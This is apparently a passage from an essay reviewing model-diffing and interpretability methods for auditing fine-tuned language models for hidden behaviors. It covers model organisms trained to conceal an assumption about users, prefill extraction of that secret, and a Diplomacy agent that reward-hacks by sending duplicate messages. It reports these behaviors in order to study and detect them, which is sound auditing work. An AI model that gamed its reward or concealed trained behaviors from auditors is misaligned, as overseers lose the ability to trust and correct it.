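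They sampled 200 new answers to these prompts from both the original and the fine-tuned model, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each answer assumed a female user. By either judge's labels, the rate was below 7% for both models. The original Gemma's rate was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the English prompts alone, the judges' labels differed on which model had the higher rate.

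In a larger search, Kempf and colleagues selected the 513 of 19,855 WildChat prompts with the highest suitability rating. The average rates again didn't differ significantly, and the fine-tuned model showed no general shift across the individual prompts.

One of the paper's examples suggests why even suitable prompts failed. A user asks for a travel-guide article on staying safe in Morocco. The fine-tuned model wrote as if for a woman in 30% of its answers to this prompt, and one answer begins a piece of advice with "As a woman". But the article is for the guide's readers, not the user. The model had learned from people asking about their own lives, whereas people often ask chatbots to write something for someone else. A prompt can therefore mention clothing, safety or health without giving the model a reason to use what it assumes about the user.

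The judges were also unreliable. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women". Gemini 2.5 Flash counted the first as assuming a female user and the second as neutral advice about local culture. It was also inconsistent about warnings not to walk alone in the dark. Errors like these add noise that hides small differences. They also mean that some of the assumptions counted in the original model's answers were probably false positives.

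A simple calculation shows how much the prompts matter. Let s be the share of prompts that could reveal a behavior, and d the difference between the models' rates on those prompts. If the models don't differ elsewhere, the difference over the whole set is

D = s × d

With s = 0.057, even a model that assumed a woman in 30% of its answers to suitable prompts would differ by 1.7 points overall from an original that never did. That is below the three-point minimum that Jiang and colleagues set for a latent, so the original SAE method would have dropped the latent before it reached the judge. With a rate of 7% and an original that never made the assumption, D would be 0.4 points, or four answers in 1,000. The measured difference was even smaller because the original made the assumption about as often as the fine-tuned model.

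The experiment therefore doesn't show which method is better at finding hidden assumptions, since the answers contained nothing for either to find. An analyst can raise s by choosing prompts on a subject of concern. For this model, a few hundred first-person questions about clothes, health and relationships might have been enough. But choosing them requires some suspicion of what might be wrong, and the method was attractive mainly because it didn't require one.

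An agent that writes its own prompts might avoid this dilemma, but the one Google DeepMind tried on the same Gemma model also missed the assumption about gender. In each run, the agent could question both models for up to ten turns and follow up on anything unusual. It found that the fine-tuned model wrote short, plain paragraphs, gave final answers to puzzles without showing its work, and no longer introduced itself as an AI before offering help in a crisis.

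Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that fine-tuning slightly damages many model organisms, and that the damage is more noticeable than the intended behavior. That would explain why an agent with ten turns would use them on the formatting. But this only partly excuses the result, because ordinary training also changes many things at once, and a dangerous change in a real model could easily be less noticeable than a new style of formatting.

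The secret was not hard to extract for someone who knew what to ask. Cywiński and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's reply themselves, with words such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They gave the result to a smaller language model, which had to guess whether the user was male or female and was right more than 90% of the time. This method uses only text, but the smaller model was told that the secret was a gender and had only two options.

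### Whether activations would reveal more

Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have uncovered the assumption. A model has to represent the user's gender somewhere to act on it, and that representation might be present even when the answer doesn't show it.

Cywiński and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. While the model denied knowing the user's gender, they ran its activations through an SAE and gave the guesser the labels of the most informative latents. They also tried the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict from them. Both techniques helped the guesser, but less than completing the model's sentence did. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment. The results therefore still depend on the prompt,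 even with full access to the model.

*Narrow fine-tuning* on a single subject can leave a much stronger trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random texts that had nothing to do with the training. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

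δ_j = average of (**x**_fine-tuned − **x**_original) at position j

They converted these averages into words. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also added the difference to the model's activations while it generated text. The model then recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

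Minder and colleagues then gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the training of 33 model organisms. With five prompts of its own, the agent identified at least the general subject or behavior for 91% of them. An agent that could only prompt the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent correctly described the training in detail for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

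This advantage for activations is impressive, but it depends on how the models were trained. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns finance, the model can reduce its error by always favoring finance, even at the start of an unrelated text. When they mixed unrelated texts into the training data of models with implanted false beliefs, the traces faded. With equal amounts of related and unrelated text, the agent's average grade was no longer higher than the grade for naming the general subject. The Gemma model was trained on ten unrelated examples for every one about gender. Cywiński and colleagues left out the unrelated data in an earlier draft, and reading the activations worked unrealistically well.

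*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, July 2026) tested more varied training. It gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. Other tools could still read the quirk from the activations much more easily in some versions than in others. One such tool, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, identified the quirk in 41.1% of trials on the directly trained models, but in only 16.3% on models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

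Szablewski and colleagues used SAEs to compare 12 versions of Gemma 3 1B that had the food or submarine quirk with the original model. They ran each version and the original on 50 general prompts and took up to 150 latents whose activation had risen most. A judge then decided from each latent's label whether it was related to the quirk. Some labels will seem relevant by accident, so they estimated a noise floor by applying the food judge to the submarine models and the submarine judge to the food models. Only one of the 12 versions exceeded the floor, with 6.2% relevant latents against a floor of 5.7%. Since the floor was the 95th percentile of the noise, one would expect 0.6 of the 12 versions to exceed it by chance.

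Prompts about the relevant subject helped in one case. When the questions concerned military matters, all five submarine models scored above the noise floor. For the food quirk, only one of seven models did, and on only one of two measures. The test used a single SAE with 16,384 latents, models of a billion parameters, and a noise floor based on seven control scores, so a larger SAE might do better. But these results don't support the idea that an ordinary SAE will expose a hidden behavior just because it is run on the altered model's own activations.

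A dictionary built for the purpose can do better. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, start from the crosscoder, which learns one set of latents for both models. A standard crosscoder uses most of its active latents for what the models share, because a rare change hardly affects the total reconstruction error. Their version adds a separate penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

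‖**Δ** − (W_fine-tuned − W_original) **z**‖²

Here **Δ** is the difference in activations, **z** holds the latents' values, and the two matrices are the decoders for the two models. Only latents reserved for differences may contribute to the prediction. The training data include answers that both models wrote to general prompts, so the method uses the models' text as well as their activations.

Kassem and colleagues found a latent tied to the planted behavior in all ten of their model organisms, including a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Older crosscoders did so for four to six. Strengthening these latents made the models misbehave more, which shows that the latents influence the behavior. When they compared two identical models as a check, no latent stood out. However, they already knew each behavior when they decided whether a latent matched it. In a separate test, GPT-5.2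 had to infer the training from the latents' examples and altered answers without knowing the subject. It did about as well as Minder and colleagues' agent on three of four kinds of model.

Ordinary SAEs have also helped to explain emergent misalignment after researchers had discovered it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Of the latents tested, it was the most effective at pushing the original model toward misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes the 200 latents that rise most after fine-tuning on each subject, then selects among them by hand, prioritizing those with labels about toxic, manipulative or mocking language. This is sensible for studying a known fault, but an analyst who didn't know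 what had changed wouldn't know which labels to favor.

*Diff Mining* compares the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before and after fine-tuning. It finds words related to the training even when the model is processing unrelated text. Like BehaviorBox, it needs these scores, not just the model's answers, but it doesn't need access to the model's internal layers.

It is still unknown whether any of these tools would have found Gemma's assumption in an open search. Both Minder and colleagues and Kassem and colleagues used models from Cywiński and colleagues, but they chose the ones that play a guessing game around a secret word. Those models give hints about the word in ordinary conversation, and an agent with only chat access already did very well on them. The gender model is also public, so anyone with the hardware could run the same test on it.

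## Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

The third pair of models that Kempf and colleagues compared had no planted behavior. The pair consisted of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model. Google released a preview of the updated version on September 25, 2025, and kept the stable one available. Both methods found changes that Google had not announced.

*Continuing to bring you our latest models* (Basu Mallick, Lall et al., 2025) listed three improvements for developers in the preview: it followed complex instructions better, gave more concise answers, with a reported 50% reduction in output tokens, and was better at transcription, images and translation. The announcement didn't mention layout, so a developer who read only that wouldn't have known to expect a change. Google was working on layout at the time, since Search Engine Journal (2025) reported formatting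 updates to its Gemini app in the same week.

The table gives shortened versions of the hypotheses that Kempf and colleagues published for this pair. The difference again combines accuracy and frequency.

| Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Difference (points) | Abstraction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based | Preview presents organized information in tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 10.6 | 3.00 |
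| LLM-based | Preview uses clear formatting, headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% | 35.0 | 3.00 |
| LLM-based | Stable version prefers continuous, narrative presentation | 84.6% | 15.6% | 10.8 | 4.33 |
| SAE | Preview uses more table syntax, specifically pipes and hyphens | 95.7% | 9.2% | 8.4 | 1.33 |
| SAE | Preview uses more section headers and lists | 78.7% | 72.4% | 41.6 | 2.67 |
| SAE | Preview uses more mathematical symbols, units and technical formatting | 78.7% | 18.8% | 10.8 | 2.67 |

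Only the LLM-based comparison described the stable version's own style, which was more conversational and used continuous prose. Continuous prose is mostly the absence of headings and lists, which may be why the SAE method didn't report it. The SAE method reported mathematical notation explicitly, while the LLM-based comparison only implied it by reporting that the stable version lacked advanced formatting.

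None of these hypotheses mentions shorter answers, although Google had announced a large reduction in length. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer could have hidden part of the reduction, and Google may have measured it on different prompts.

### Counting tables and equations

Chatbots usually write tables in Markdown, a plain-text notation that separates columns with vertical bars and the header from the data with a row of hyphens. A simple program can search for this pattern, so Kempf and colleagues could check the finding without an LLM judge. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and LaTeX equations appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%, respectively.

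The judge's results for tables are close to the count. The accuracy and frequency in the first row imply that the judge chose the preview 55 times and the stable version twice on the 500 held-out prompts, a difference of 10.6 points, compared with 13.2 from the count. The count must cover a different set of answers, because 0.7% of 500 is not a whole number. It would fit the 1,000 prompts used to propose the hypotheses, and two samples of these sizes could easily differ by a few points by chance.

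The match is looser for mathematics. The judge chose the preview on 74 prompts and the stable version on 20, a difference of 10.8 points, but LaTeX equations rose by only 5.9. The hypothesis also covers units and precise measurements, which a search for LaTeX would miss, so the count supports only part of it. Kempf and colleagues report no count for headings, which show the largest difference in the table, though a program could find them just as easily.

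### The same change at two levels of abstraction

The two hypotheses about tables describe the same change in different terms. The LLM-based hypothesis is that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE-based one refers to the "pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters" that make up a table. The raters scored the first at 3.0 for abstraction and the second at 1.33. Yet the judge gave them almost the same accuracy and similar frequencies, so both methods found the change here.

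For the Gemini pair, the mean accuracy across all hypotheses was 72.3% for the SAE method and 63.4% for the LLM-based method. Both methods averaged above 87% for the two fine-tuned models. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the differences between the Gemini versions are subtler or depend more on context. Guessing would give about 50%, so many of the hypotheses about this pair are probably poor guides to any single answer.

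The SAE method probably did better partly because its hypothesis was worded more narrowly. A judge can check for specific features like "section headers" and "lists", whereas two answers can both have "clear formatting". The narrower hypothesis was right more often (78.7% against 70.0%). Kempf and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which narrow hypotheses are easier to verify but usually apply to fewer prompts.

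The methods differed most clearly in abstraction in all three experiments. The LLM-based hypotheses had mean abstraction scores between 3.8 and 4.3, and the SAE's had means between 2.4 and 3.5. The gap was widest for the Gemma model trained to assume a female user, where the means were 4.17 and 2.71. The SAE's scores also varied more, because its hypotheses ranged from single characters to general behavior. Mean interest scores were low for both methods, between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5.

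### Why the SAE stays close to the wording

Part of the explanation is that Jiang and colleagues instruct the relabeling model to give the most specific property of the marked tokens. When pipes and hyphens are highlighted, the model will naturally describe those characters.

The SAE's training also contributes. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) point out in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that much of a token's activation has to encode the token's position in the text and what comes next. An SAE that reconstructs one token at a time must reproduce these details, and its training does not separate them from the character of the whole answer.

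A third reason is sparsity itself, the pressure to describe each activation with few latents. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that this pressure favors a cue that recurs in one form over a behavior that takes many forms. When a model reconsiders a step in its reasoning, for example, it may often write "wait", but it can phrase the reconsidering itself in countless ways. They represent an activation from such text as

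**h** = a**v**₁ + b**g**

Here **v**₁ is the direction for the cue, and **g**, a random mixture of k − 1 other directions, represents the many forms of the behavior. The behavior's strength along each of these directions is typically about b/√(k − 1), so it shrinks as the number of forms grows. Even if the dictionary contains exactly the right directions, the standard sparsity penalty λ reduces the size of every latent's value by λ/2 and sets values smaller than λ/2 to zero.

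Suppose that a and b are both 1, so the cue and the behavior are equally strong overall, and that λ is 0.4. The cue's latent falls from 1 to 0.8. If the behavior is spread over 100 directions, each has a typical size of 0.1, and most fall below the cutoff of 0.2 and disappear. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected share of the behavior's squared magnitude that survives is at most

Ψ(u) = √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

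In this example u is 2, so at most 5.4% survives, compared with 64% for the cue. They prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the k largest values.

They then tested latents that other researchers might take for signs of reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents whose highest activations differed most between worked reasoning and ordinary text, much as an analyst selects latents that differ between two models. Inserting a few of a latent's strongest tokens into ordinary text raised the activation of 45% to 90% of these latents. For 248 of the remaining latents, Gemini 3 Pro wrote counterexamples, including text that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning latent.

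Some of the latents responded to stock phrases such as "The problem asks". This affects how to interpret the earlier experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the SAE's largest finding under the evaluation prompt was that answers restated the problem in almost the same words. That finding accurately describes the text, but an analyst couldn't infer from it that Gemini was reasoning more carefully.

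Ma and colleagues use their mathematics to motivate the tests, not to fully explain how SAEs learn. Their standard is also strict, since a latent that usually tracks reasoning could fail it, as could one that only detects "wait". They also tested single latents, while a hypothesis can combine several. The SAE's main hypothesis about the Qwen model's harmful advice received the maximum abstraction score of 5, so the method can describe general behavior when enough latents indicate it.

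### Training on longer stretches of text

If training on single tokens is part of the cause, training on longer passages should give more abstract latents. Der and colleagues trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole conversation turn, so that details specific to one token largely cancel out. One test answer wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. An ordinary SAE had active latents for digits and numerical reasoning, while the SAE trained on averages also had one for incorrect answers to such puzzles. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand to show the contrast, but it is the kind of error that was missing from the results of the SAE comparison of LLaVA-Next and Vicuna.

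Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained several SAEs with the same number of latents on the same billion tokens, varying whether the SAE reconstructed single tokens or the average over 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of 1,000 latents, 34.8% of those trained on averages represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level SAE. A latent counted as representing a high-level concept only if its strongest examples shared a meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain.

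They also removed cue words such as "wait" from passages in which someone abandons a plan and tries another. The SAE trained on averages still detected 66% of these passages, while the two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. On the original passages, a token-level SAE did best. It used the design from *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which encourages some latents to stay similar from one token to the next.

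### When an exact cue is more useful

A low abstraction score isn't necessarily a fault. A program can count pipes in any later release, whereas checking for a "narrative-driven" style requires a judge. Developers whose products display plain text also need to know the exact characters, because their users would see pipes and hyphens instead of a table.

In tests by Der and colleagues, token-level latents were better for recognizing a text, but the averaged SAE was better for summarizing it. They gave a language model the descriptions of the latents active in one answer and asked it to pick that answer out of ten. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with token-level latents ranked by their highest activation, the same summary used in the Gemini comparison, and 73.9% of the time with the averaged SAE. But when a judge chose which set of descriptions covered the answer's general characteristics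 more completely, the averaged SAE won 79.7% of the direct comparisons.

A behavior can occur without the cue used to detect it. A search for pipes would miss a table written in HTML, and a model could drop a stock phrase without changing how it solves problems. Kempf and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using an SAE to detect differences and a language model to summarize them.

### Tokens where the models' predictions diverge

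Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that uses neither an SAE nor a list of differences written by a language model. It looks for "fork tokens", the points in an answer where two models disagree most about what comes next. One model writes an answer, and both models then process it and give probabilities for each next token. The score at position i is

score_i = KL_i / (H₁,i + H₂,i)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Kempf and colleagues estimate it from the 20 most likely tokens. H₁ and H₂ are the two models' entropies, which are high when a model is unsure. Dividing by the entropies favors points where both models are confident but disagree.

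For example, suppose only two tokens are possible. If one model assigns them probabilities of 95% and 5% and the other assigns the reverse, the divergence is 2.65, the entropies add up to 0.40, and the score is about 6.7. If the probabilities are 70% and 30% instead, the score is about 0.28.

At each high-scoring token, both models continue the text 20 times, and an LLM judge proposes what distinguishes the continuations. Kempf and colleagues give three examples from the Gemini pair:

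- In a linear algebra answer, the preview always opened the equation with two dollar signs, which put it on its own line, while the stable version always used one, which keeps it within the sentence.
- In an answer offering anniversary messages, the preview always introduced the options with Markdown headings, and the stable version always used bold text.
- In advice about a disconnecting mouse, both used headings, but the stable version wrote nearly the same one, "How to Fix It (The Solutions)", in 18 of 20 continuations. The preview's headings varied.

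The dollar signs matter for the earlier count of equations because a program that searched only for double dollar signs would register greater use of that notation as an increase in mathematics.

Kempf and colleagues found no more interesting differences this way and suspect that token-level methods are inherently poorly suited to producing abstract hypotheses. The score probably adds to the problem. Models can be almost certain about a formatting convention, so a disagreement there scores very high, while a more cautious tone might slightly change the probabilities of many words and never produce a fork. But token predictions can reveal more when used differently. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that amplifies the differences between two models' predictions during generation. This exposed words that were related to implanted behaviors and would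 normally be too unlikely to appear.

Some of the low-level findings may simply reflect how Google's models differ. Google DeepMind had an LLM agent compare Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with 2.5 Flash-Lite without an SAE, and instructed it to look for suitably abstract differences. One of its three most interesting findings was still that the older model ended every answer with an extra line break. Another was that the older model refused unsafe requests with a brief stock reply, while the newer one sometimes complied and otherwise explained its refusal and offered alternatives.

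## A model learning to play Diplomacy, and what people could do with the findings

The comparisons so far were between different models, or between a model and a single altered version of it. Training produces a long series of versions, and a developer may want to know what changed and when. In February 2026, Yan and colleagues used an SAE to study this in the records of a language model learning the board game Diplomacy. They also tested whether people could use the findings. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for SAE latents.

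### The game and the training runs

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in 1901 and compete for 34 supply centers, provinces that let their owner maintain armies and fleets. A player who holds 18 wins. The players negotiate before each round of moves, but their promises aren't binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. The game has no dice, and taking a defended province requires support from another unit, so players need allies and must judge when an ally will turn on them.

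*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets language models play the game. The software describes the board in words, lists the legal orders and delivers the players' messages. Yan and colleagues used it to train Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to play France. Their agent (a model that acts through software tools) can keep a private diary and must call a tool to end each phase of the game.

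They trained it by reinforcement learning. The agent plays many games, a formula scores each one, and training makes the choices in high-scoring games more likely. The score, or reward, has these parts:

- 1.0 for each supply center gained, and −1.0 for each one lost
- 0.2 for each center above the starting number
- 0.02 for each message sent during a movement phase, with a penalty of 0.05 in the phases for retreats and adjustments
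- −0.1 for a malformed tool call.

At each training step, the agent played eight groups of 16 games. The games in a group start from the same conditions, and training compares each game's reward with the group's average:

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_16) / 16

The agent becomes more likely to write what it wrote in game i if A_i is positive, and less likely if A_i is negative. Because A_i applies to the whole game, a positive value reinforces the moves that won territory along with any habits that had nothing to do with winning.

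The two runs, of 25 steps each, produced 6,400 games and cost about $30,000. The agent improved in only one run. The main analysis covers 900 games from that run, six from each of six groups at every step.

### From 262,000 latents to a few dozen hypotheses

The reader model is Google's Gemma 3 27B, with an SAE of 262,000 latents at layer 31. A game record is about 50,000 tokens long, far longer than the chatbot answers in the earlier studies. Yan and colleagues therefore split each record into spans of 1,024 tokens, starting a new span every 512 tokens. Most tokens appear in two spans, one of which includes at least 512 tokens of earlier text as context.

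They count activations only on the agent's own words, which include its reasoning, messages and diary. Without this restriction, a latent's activations could seem to change with training just because the opponents wrote differently or the game software reported different events.

For each latent and each game, the researchers compute whether the latent is active at all, its highest value, its average and its sum. They then measure how each of these four numbers changes with the training step, using two kinds of correlation, which gives eight scores per latent. Spearman's correlation ranks the games by the number and by the training step, and is 1 if the rankings match exactly and −1 if they are opposite. Isotonic correlation is based on fitting a curve that can only rise or only fall. The sum with Spearman's correlation produced the largest share of hypotheses that later passed testing, but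 the researchers kept all eight scores because different scores tended to reveal different behaviors.

About 60% of the latents correlated positively with training. Length may be one reason, as with the chatbot answers, because the reward for messages would encourage the agent to write more. A rise in a latent's average is stronger evidence that what the agent writes has changed.

A language model then labels the latents and rates from 1 to 5 how much each reveals about the agent's behavior. Many labels are accurate but useless alone. For instance, a latent for "our", "my" and "your" is uninformative until someone notices that the agent uses these words when it proposes alliances. Yan and colleagues therefore introduced a step that combines latents into groups they call meta-features. A language model drops the latents rated below 3, groups those that reflect similar behavior and change in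 the same direction, and writes one hypothesis for each group. In the example from their instructions, the possessive words join "coordinate", "support" and "I propose" in a meta-feature for alliance-building language.

They also had language models summarize the games without an SAE. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed each record to about 10,000 tokens, quoting the agent's messages and diary entries exactly. It then condensed the 36 summaries from each training step into one. Claude Opus 4.5 read the 50 resulting summaries and proposed hypotheses about how the agent had changed. Since each run had 25 steps, 50 summaries would cover both runs, while the SAE hypotheses came from the successful run alone. Including the failed run may have kept Claude from finding some trends.

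### Napoleon, foreign languages and garbled text

One meta-feature, which combines four latents, described an imperial persona. As training progressed, the agent increasingly wrote as a monarch, with royal titles, talk of empire and references to Napoleon. The latents for empire and royal titles rose sharply at step 13. Yan and colleagues checked this trend by counting related keywords, adjusted for the amount of text, and by measuring how close in meaning the agent's messages and diary entries were to each latent's label. Both measures rose along with the latents, so longer records are unlikely to explain the persona.

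The agent also increasingly negotiated in French, Italian and other languages, issued ultimatums and divided the map into "your area" and "my area". Garbled text became more common and tool errors less common. Another meta-feature tracked the agent correcting itself mid-thought, often with the word "Wait". Such a cue can activate a latent whether or not any reasoning takes place, as Ma and colleagues found with other latents.

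Some of these habits may have spread because training did not discourage them. Developers often add a penalty for departing too far from the original model, but Yan and colleagues did not. If the agent happened to write as Napoleon in a few games that went well, training would have reinforced the persona along with the moves. The persona's correlation with training therefore doesn't show that it helped the agent win.

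The LLM summaries led to broader hypotheses, such as growing aggression toward Germany, more deception and fewer early eliminations. Kempf and colleagues found the same difference in abstraction between the two kinds of method. In the Diplomacy comparison, the inputs also differed. The summaries covered whole games, including the results of the agent's moves, while the SAE analysis processed about a thousand tokens at a time and counted only the agent's words.

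### Duplicate messages and the reward formula

One latent tracked the agent sending the same message repeatedly. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Fifty messages earn 1.0 point, the same as capturing a supply center. The agent can take up to 40 turns in a phase, so sending one message per turn would earn 0.8 points in a movement phase without any gain on the board.

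Because rewards are compared within groups, even a small bonus matters. Suppose all 16 games in a group end with the same territory, but the agent sends 20 extra messages in one of them. That game's reward is 0.40 higher, so its A is +0.375, while the other 15 each have an A of −0.025. Training then favors the game with the extra messages, and repeating an old message is the easiest way to produce them.

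Yan and colleagues expected this once they considered the formula. While reading the records, they were surprised to find that the agent also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. The latents for the two behaviors rose and fell together, and a text search confirmed both behaviors. In a later version of their abstract, Yan and colleagues describe this as a rewarded behavior generalizing to similar actions that bring no reward. A simpler mechanism could also contribute, because A applies to a whole game, so any duplicate diary entries in a game with many duplicate messages would be reinforced too. Retraining without the message bonus would show whether the bonus caused either kind of duplicate.

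A developer might have predicted the duplicate messages from the reward formula without an SAE. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this kind of objection to hypotheses from interpretability tools. It describes a test on published cases in which such a tool had suggested why a model behaved in a certain way. A language model that received only a description of each behavior included the tool's explanation in its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. In the Diplomacy case, one could give a language model the formula and ask what bad habits to expect. It might well guess the duplicate messages, but it seems less likely to guess Napoleon or the diary. The paper also counts scanning large numbers of transcripts for unusual text as a valuable use of these tools, which is closer to what the SAE did here.

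### An early sign of the failed run

Until step 9, the two runs had similar rewards, so a developer couldn't have used them to tell which run would fail. Yan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 20 latents to tell which run a game came from. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random game from one run above a random game from the other. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The classifier's AUC was at least 0.8 from step 6 onward and nearly perfect after step 9.

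A single latent accounted for most of this. It tracked correct use of the tool that ends a phase, which the agent learned only in the successful run. This may be the study's most practical finding, because a developer who noticed the problem at step 6 could have stopped the run and fixed it.

But the researchers already knew which run had failed. A developer monitoring a live run wouldn't yet have a completed failed run to train the classifier on. Two successful runs might also be easy to tell apart, for example if the agent role-played Napoleon in one and a plain-spoken general in the other, so a high AUC alone doesn't show that a run is failing. Missing tool calls are a much clearer sign, and once a developer knows to look for them, a program can count them in the logs.

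### Ratings by three developers

Yan and colleagues asked three developers who had built and debugged the Diplomacy training environment to rate 54 hypotheses. Of these, 14 came from the LLM summaries, 20 from meta-features and 20 from single latents drawn at random from the 200 most correlated with training. The developers saw three examples with each hypothesis but weren't told its source. They answered yes or no to whether the hypothesis was helpful enough to explore further and whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples.

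The table gives the share of "yes" answers, along with the results of a separate test with LLM judges.

| Source of hypotheses | Helpful | Interpretable | Significantly helped LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Meta-features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single latents | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The LLM summaries and meta-features scored too closely on both ratings to tell which is better. Three raters judged each hypothesis, so 90% for 14 hypotheses is 38 of 42 answers, and 85% for 20 hypotheses is 51 of 60. The developers said the summaries' findings about long-term strategy were very helpful.

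Single latents did clearly worse than meta-features, but grouping wasn't the only difference between them. The meta-features contain only latents that had passed the filter for interest, while the 20 single latents were a random sample. When Yan and colleagues applied the filter to single latents, more of them passed the judges' test, though still a smaller share than of the meta-features. Grouping without the filter did about as well as grouping with it, which suggests the grouping itself helps.

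### LLM judges guessing which sample came later

A hypothesis that seems sensible to an expert may not help a reader recognize the change it describes. To test whether a hypothesis helps, Yan and colleagues showed LLM judges two 250-token samples of the agent's text, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and asked which came earlier or later. The judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast) answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. The uplift is their accuracy with the hypothesis minus their accuracy without it.

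A hypothesis counted as helpful if it raised accuracy and passed McNemar's test, which considers only the answers that changed. If b answers went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the usual statistic is

(c − b)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The meta-feature for self-correction had an uplift of 53.0 points, compared with 46.8 for the Napoleon persona, 44.0 for questions that gather intelligence, 41.7 for dividing the map into spheres and 34.0 for switching languages.

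However, the shares in the last column of the table do not rank the three sources fairly. A single-latent hypothesis about words such as "alliance" and "cooperation" failed the test (p = 0.071) with an uplift of 35.0 points, while the meta-feature for switching languages passed easily with 34.0. A hypothesis from the summaries, about proposing pacts while planning to attack, also failed (p = 0.653), with an uplift of 26.7 points.

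These numbers can't all come from tests of the same size. Yan and colleagues describe 50 pairs of samples per hypothesis, each judged by three judges, for 150 answers in total. With 150 answers, an uplift of 26.7 points would be a net gain of 40 correct answers. McNemar's statistic would be at least 40²/150 = 10.7, and the p-value would be at most about 0.001. The published p-value must come from far fewer pairs, perhaps because the summaries quoted few suitable passages. A smaller test needs a larger uplift to reach significance, so some hypotheses may have failed for lack of data.

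The summaries and the single latents had about the same average uplift (8.3 and 8.0 points), a measure that doesn't depend on passing a significance test. The short samples also put the summaries at a disadvantage. Each sample covers about half a percent of a game, which is often enough text to show a royal title but rarely enough to show both a promise and the later betrayal.

### Samples from places where a latent was active

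The way the researchers chose the samples also favors the SAE. In the main version of the test, the sample that should show the behavior comes from a passage where the latent was strongly active, and the other is a random passage. For hypotheses from the summaries, the sample that should show the behavior is the text around a quotation that a language model had picked as an illustration.

A short calculation shows what this does. Suppose that a behavior grows with training and appears in a share e of early passages and a share l of late ones. A judge who recognizes it perfectly picks the passage that has it as the later one, and guesses if both or neither do. In the main version, the late passage always shows the behavior, so

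accuracy = (1 − e) + e/2 = 1 − e/2

If both passages are random, then

accuracy = 1/2 + (l − e)/2

With e = 2% and l = 10%, accuracy is 99% in the main version and 54% with random passages. If the behavior stayed at 2%, accuracy would still be 99% in the main version but 50% with random passages. The main version therefore tests whether a judge can recognize the latent's passages from its label, but it can't show that the behavior increased.

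Yan and colleagues also ran the test with both samples drawn at random. The average uplift for single latents fell from 8.0 to 7.0 points, and the average for summaries stayed at 8.3. They conclude that how the samples are chosen makes little difference. The small drop is surprising, because the calculation predicts a large one for any latent with a clear label. Perhaps many of the labels were too vague to help much in either version of the test.

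Yan and colleagues give no such figures for the meta-features, whose scores could fall the most. An uplift of 40 points over guessing on random passages would require l to exceed e by 80 points. The agent is unlikely to have written as Napoleon in 80% or more of its late passages. They preferred the main version partly because random samples require many more pairs for a reliable result, which is true of any behavior that appears in few passages.

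The judges also agreed much more when they had a hypothesis. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several judges, rose from 0.04 to 0.61, and when all three agreed they were right 97% of the time. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence of a genuine shared signal. The agreement shows that the judges could recognize the behaviors, but they would also agree about a recognizable behavior that had not changed. The keyword count is better evidence that the Napoleon persona grew, because it doesn't depend on choosing samples.

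### The same test with people

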